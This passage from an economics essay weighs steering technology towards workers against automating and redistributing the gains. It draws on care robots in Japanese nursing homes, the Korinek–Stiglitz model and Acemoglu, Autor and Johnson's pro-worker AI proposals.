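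These are large effects for machines subsidized by at most about $1,000 each, and the simple comparison shows only 3 to 8 per cent more staff in homes with robots. The conclusion that robots did not displace carers is safer than the exact percentages. All the gains were in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time and carry fewer benefits. The survey did not record hours, so homes may have divided the same amount of work among more people. Whether this counts as greater employability depends on how the number of jobs is weighed against their quality, which Atkinson never specified.

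The evidence on human contact is mixed. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that carers in homes with robots shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks, and that residents had fewer pressure sores and spent less time under restraint. These are correlations from a survey of homes between 2020 and 2022. It also found more falls in homes with robots that help residents move about. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits save labour, but some residents may have lost company they wanted.

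James Wright, who observed carers at a Japanese home for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, was more critical. According to *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (2024), a review of the book, he found that the robots gave staff extra work, and that a lifting robot called Hug reduced the joking and gossip that usually accompany lifting. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, and over 85 per cent agreed that lifting robots eased the physical strain on carers. Both may be right, since a robot can reduce both strain and conversation. Managers may also notice the reduced strain more readily than the lost conversation.

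### A ministry in 2015

A British ministry that followed Atkinson's advice in *Foreign Affairs* might have moved research money from driverless cars, which he expected to eliminate jobs, to home-care technology. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has since opened a taxi service without paid drivers. It began serving the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and later expanded to other American cities.

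The effect on the number of driving jobs also depends on how many more rides people take. If driverless cabs carried half of all passengers, the total number of rides would have to double for human drivers to keep the same amount of work. The ministry could reasonably have guessed that rides would not grow so fast, but it could not have known when the cabs would arrive or how many passengers would use them.

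It also could not have done much to stop them. Public money had mattered earlier, when the American defence research agency DARPA held races for driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005. By 2015 large companies were paying for the work themselves, and a cut in British grants would have made little difference. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general dilemma in 1980: while a technology is easy to redirect, people do not know enough about its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. A government can still decide whether to license driverless taxis on its streets, but the Prospect reviewer expected taxi drivers to lobby over that kind of decision.

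The choice would also have had a drawback for the people Atkinson wanted to help. *Can Self-Driving Cars Redefine Old Age?* (Crowe, June 2015) reported an estimate by the International Longevity Centre UK that driverless cars could free nearly 1.5 million older people in Britain who were stuck at home for lack of suitable public transport. This was a forecast, and cheaper taxis or better buses might have helped the same people. But Atkinson's two categories overlapped, since a car that takes a frail person to the doctor also helps her keep living at home.

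His prediction that home-care technology would increase the demand for carers is harder to check. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, cited a projection that the number of older people who have difficulty with at least one daily activity, such as eating or bathing, would grow from 2.9 million in 2015 to 4.8 million in 2035. Demand for carers would therefore rise with or without new devices, and a ministry could easily mistake the effect of ageing for the success of its programme. *Help at Home*, a research review by the NIHR, the British public funder of health research, found important gaps in the evidence on such devices despite considerable investment. The Japanese results do not fill these gaps because they come from nursing homes, where one monitoring system can cover many beds and staff are always nearby.

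The ministry would probably have been right about the effect of driverless cars on jobs but unable to act on it. It might have rejected Japan's care robots because of a mistaken assumption. It would have done better to pay for several kinds of care equipment in some districts and not in others, and to count staff, hours and visits before buying more. Japan's prefectures created such a comparison unintentionally. England ran a proper trial of telecare, but many of the managers responsible for buying it misunderstood the results.

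## Whether to steer technology or automate and share the gains

Even a government that could predict how technologies affect workers might do better to leave the choice of technology to firms. It could let them automate wherever machines are cheaper, then tax the gains and pay the people who lose. In *On three canonical responses to labour saving technical change*, Kanbur (2018) describes taxes and transfers as one of three responses to machines that replace workers. The others are to train more people in the skills employers want and, following Atkinson, to change the path of technology.

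### Why economists favour cash

Kanbur explains that economists regard direct cash as the most efficient form of help and expect more waste from indirect methods, such as subsidising work in a steel factory. Suppose the factory pays a worker £25,000 a year, a machine could do his job for £15,000, and he could earn £18,000 elsewhere. Replacing him saves the factory £10,000 and costs him £7,000. The government could take £7,000 from the factory to replace his lost pay and still leave the factory £3,000 better off. To persuade the factory to keep him, the government would have to pay it £10,000.

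The answer changes if the worker cannot find another job, because cash would then have to replace the full £25,000, while a £10,000 subsidy would still keep him employed. Kanbur expects many such "marooned workers", such as a 40-year-old steelworker who cannot become a computer programmer and will need support for decades. Education would come too late for the steelworker because it takes 15 to 20 years to have an effect. Steering research towards better tools for workers could easily take as long.

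The British think tank IPPR was more hopeful about new jobs in its 2017 discussion paper, *Managing automation*. It expected automation to move people between jobs without eliminating work overall, and to create new wealth. It therefore wanted the government to speed up automation and build institutions to share the gains, including through wider ownership of capital. On this view, Atkinson's warehouse robots would be welcome as long as ordinary people owned part of them.

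### What compensation leaves out

Automation can make everyone better off only if governments keep collecting the gains and paying them out. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, doubted that a society could sustain the large transfers it would need if AI displaced much of the workforce. The British benefit cuts of the 1980s, which Atkinson partly blamed for rising inequality, support their doubt. But a new government can also cancel a research programme, so steering is politically safer than transfers only where its effects outlast the policy, as path dependence suggests they sometimes do.

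Work also gives people things that a payment does not. Kanbur argues that cash cannot fully replace a way of life built around the dignity of an earned wage. He adds that some societies accept means tests while others find them humiliating, and that people on public works schemes want to do something useful rather than dig holes and fill them in again. Steering might not give workers much dignity either, if they knew that their jobs existed only because the government had held back a cheaper machine.

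Atkinson proposed both steering technology and sharing its gains. Proposal 6 in his book would pay everyone a capital endowment, or minimum inheritance, on reaching adulthood. Proposal 7 would create a public Investment Authority to run a sovereign wealth fund, which would hold company shares and property for the state. If robots raised capital's share of income, the public would receive some of the increase. Because shares carry votes, the fund could also influence how companies use technology, which someone saving for a pension usually cannot do. His participation income would go to people who contribute by working, studying or caring for others, which partly addresses the concern about dignity.

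Britain had already tried a small version of the capital endowment. From 2005 the government paid at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for each child born since September 2002. The coalition government elected in 2010 ended the payments, but children who already had accounts kept the money. An endowment may therefore survive a change of government better than a benefit does, but only for people who have already received it.

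### When steering is worth its cost

Korinek and Stiglitz have worked on both approaches. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), they argued that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers with taxes that do not distort the economy. In later work on steering, they examined what to do when transfers are costly or impossible.

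Korinek and Stiglitz imagine a planner who chooses technology for the good of society as a whole. If transfers cost nothing, she picks whatever technology produces the most and then divides the output as she likes. If she cannot make transfers, she accepts lower output in return for higher incomes for poorer people. In one of their models, her only choice is the fraction *A* of tasks that machines perform. With capital *K* and labour *L*,

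output = (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

and workers receive the fraction 1 − *A* of output. Korinek and Stiglitz give no numbers, but with 40 units of capital and 60 of labour their formula produces these results:

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |

A free market would automate 40 per cent of tasks, which maximises output. Stopping at 30 per cent takes 10.6 from owners but gives workers only 8.5, because output falls by 2.1. The government could instead tax owners and pay workers, but it would lose some of the money to administration and to people changing their behaviour to avoid the tax. If *c* is the fraction lost, steering is the cheaper method when

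fall in output < *c* × fall in owners' income

In this example, steering to 30 per cent is worthwhile when the tax system loses more than about 20p of every pound. Going from 30 to 20 per cent is worthwhile only if it loses more than about 60p. A government with a moderately wasteful tax system should therefore steer a little and rely on transfers for the rest. In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) conclude more generally that steering becomes more desirable as the safety net becomes less efficient. The example doesn't account for owners who respond by investing less or moving their capital abroad.

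The planner also has to know which innovations help workers, and making workers more productive does not always help them. In Atkinson's robot model, where machines can do exactly what workers do, more productive workers earn more. Korinek and Stiglitz think it more realistic that capital and labour are hard to substitute for each other. Firms with a given stock of machines then have little use for the extra work that more productive workers can do, and labour's share of income falls. A planner who favours workers would improve the machines instead, so employability cannot simply mean output per worker.

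In the latest version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering first rise as technology makes labour less valuable, then decline beyond a critical threshold, after which policy should shift towards redistribution. The benefits rise at first because falling wages mean that workers need larger transfers, which waste more money. They later decline because steering helps by raising wages, and wages eventually become so low that raising them adds little. A technology that increases pay by 10 per cent is worth £3,000 a year to someone earning £30,000, but only £300 to someone earning £3,000.

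Kanbur quotes Atkinson's proposal and calls changing the path of technology "perhaps the most powerful response of all". In their introduction, Korinek and Stiglitz credit the 1980 textbook by Atkinson and Stiglitz for their method of analysing policy, but they do not mention Atkinson's 2015 proposal.

A state could also avoid the cost of taxes by earning the money itself. Castellacci (2025), in *Innovation and Income Inequalities*, modelled this with figures for the American economy. In his model, public companies compete with private ones to develop inventions, while machines displace workers whose skills are too low. He simulated several packages of benefits and retraining for the unemployed, some funded by higher taxes and others by the public companies' profits.

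The packages that relied on public research scored highest when Castellacci weighted everyone's welfare equally. The unemployed gained relative to others, the gap between workers and owners narrowed, and output per person grew faster because the government avoided taxes that discourage work. The advantage shrank as he gave owners more weight than workers. The result depends on the assumption that public companies can develop inventions that sell, which people who doubt governments can pick winners would dispute. The model also mainly tests who owns inventions, since new designs affect production in the same way whoever develops them. That makes it closer to Atkinson's investment fund than to his technology proposal, although Castellacci takes the idea from Mazzucato.

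### Pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply the idea of steering to AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only one of their five kinds of technology is certain to meet this standard.

| What the technology does | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
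| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cables | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Uncertain |
| Creates new tasks for people | Fibre-optic cabling | Yes |

A cable stripper lets an electrician do more work in a day, but she earns less if the price of that work falls far enough. Fibre-optic cabling created new work that required new expertise.

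This is more precise than "employability", but officials could still find it hard to apply. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work and checks the results. They consider it potentially pro-worker, but not the app that Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, though they guess that the technology is much the same. They attribute the difference to the employer's intent, and admit they cannot tell whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant to monitor and dismiss workers too. A research funder could not tell this from examining the software.

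Their definition also leaves out part of what Atkinson wanted. It emphasizes expertise, which must be scarce to command high pay. Someone who delivers meals on wheels and stays to talk uses abilities that many people have, so a tool that gave her more time for conversation might not count as pro-worker.

Acemoglu and colleagues supply some of the evidence Atkinson lacked on why firms automate too much. They cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Replacing these workers can raise profits even if it lowers productivity, because the firm no longer pays that premium. The company Atkinson described, which wanted to be free of a demanding workforce, would have the same motive.

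They propose nine policies. Governments would set goals for AI in health care and education, hire their own AI experts, fund research on how people and AI can work well together, and run prize competitions. Governments would also tax hiring workers and buying equipment or software equally, enforce competition law against dominant AI firms, and give workers a say in how AI develops. Finally, they would protect workers' expertise from unpaid use as training data and relax licensing rules, such as those that reserve certain tasks for doctors when nurse practitioners could do them.

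Atkinson had already suggested using research money, public purchasing and workers' bargaining power, but the paper cites nothing by him. Acemoglu knew his work, having written about the Atkinson–Stiglitz theory in 2015. The new paper also suggests which measures could matter most. Government insurance paid $2.1 trillion of American health spending in 2023, while the federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research. Public insurers' decisions about what to pay for may therefore influence medical AI far more than research grants do.

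California has adopted a version of this aim. According to Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts*, an order of May 2026 tells the state's business office to help firms adopt "opportunity AI". This help may include teaching firms to use it in ways that support training and keep workers employed. The order does not define the term, so officials face the same problem of definition as with employability. The order also requires them to consider ways to support worker ownership. In its preamble, the Office of the Governor of California (2026) presents the state's children's savings accounts as a way to widen access to capital, much as Atkinson's endowment would. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) likewise combines steering with support for workers, in a framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts".

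### When machines replace expertise

Automation can also create opportunities for workers with fewer skills. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that automation's effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks machines take over than on whether they take over human tasks. If a machine does the part of a job that requires rare expertise, people without that expertise can do the rest. A policy that favoured tools for existing experts could keep those people out of such jobs.

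Technology that opened taxi driving to more people helped many newcomers, who presumably preferred driving to their alternatives, but hurt established drivers. Satellite navigation let people drive a taxi without first learning the streets, and ride-hailing apps made it easier to find passengers. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. Over the same period, their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for all workers.

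In *wtf is pro worker ai*, a reply to the pro-worker paper, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans observes that expertise earns more when it is scarce, but giving more workers a capability makes it less scarce. Universal schooling reduced the premium for being able to read, yet few people consider it bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call technologies that spread expertise uncertain rather than harmful, but the comparison with schooling shows how demanding their standard is. A government that funded only technologies certain to help every worker would have to refuse many that help the poorest.

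Gans also complains that the nine policies have no clear connection to any market failure that biases AI against workers. That is a fair criticism of hiring more AI experts into government, which could serve almost any policy, but not of the tax proposal. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that American taxes fall more heavily on firms that hire people than on firms that buy software to replace them. Taxing both equally would remove that bias without requiring officials to judge each technology.

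The two sides returned to the subject in an October 2026 debate, which Gans (2026) collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu argued that if AI will shape the future of a democratic society, democratic institutions should decide AI's direction. Gans objected to Acemoglu's separate proposal to confine AI to safe uses, arguing that it would hold back discovery and leave experiments to a few. His objection would also apply to steering by prohibition, but much less to steering through changes in taxes or public purchasing.

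### Whether a pro-worker direction would last

A tool that helps workers today may be able to replace them once it improves. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

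Acemoglu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. They argued that a machine must be almost flawless to replace an expert, but can be useful as an assistant even if it often makes mistakes. An agent that fails on nearly three projects in five still needs someone to check its work, so their distinction holds for now. But AI is improving so fast that it is risky to spend years developing tools on the assumption that people will always check its work. The index covers work that freelancers can do remotely, so it is weaker evidence about electricians or carers.

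Working alongside AI may even speed up workers' replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms are training AI on their employees' expert performance, and compare this to asking workers to train an apprentice who will take their jobs. An AI assistant that records how an electrician diagnoses faults could supply the data for a system that diagnoses them without her. How long the other policies remain useful could therefore depend on whether workers control such data, as Acemoglu and colleagues propose.

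They also argue that it would be foolish to plan only for a future in which AI makes human expertise unnecessary. This is a good reason to spend something on pro-worker tools as insurance, but it does not establish how much. Korinek and Stiglitz's threshold suggests watching wages rather than test scores. Technology that raises displaced workers' pay is worth having if they can still earn a reasonable living. If their wages approach zero, they will need income from another source.

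*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) works out what that might require. In its model, AI lowers the wages of the workers it can replace and raises those of the people needed to build it. A government can tax the second group to support the first without slowing AI down. If it only wants to preserve the displaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because the economy grows while the cost of support does not. If it wants those workers to share equally in the gains, the rate has to keep rising. Both results assume that taxes do not affect how much people work. This makes *c* zero in the earlier condition, so the model gives no reason to steer technology for the sake of incomes.

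There may still be reasons to steer technology other than raising wages. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that firms give too little weight to the meaning and company that people find in work, because the market does not price them properly. As labour loses economic value, they would have the planner focus more on human well-being and less on productivity. A government that had stopped trying to raise wages through technology could still, for example, pay for a person to deliver meals on wheels.
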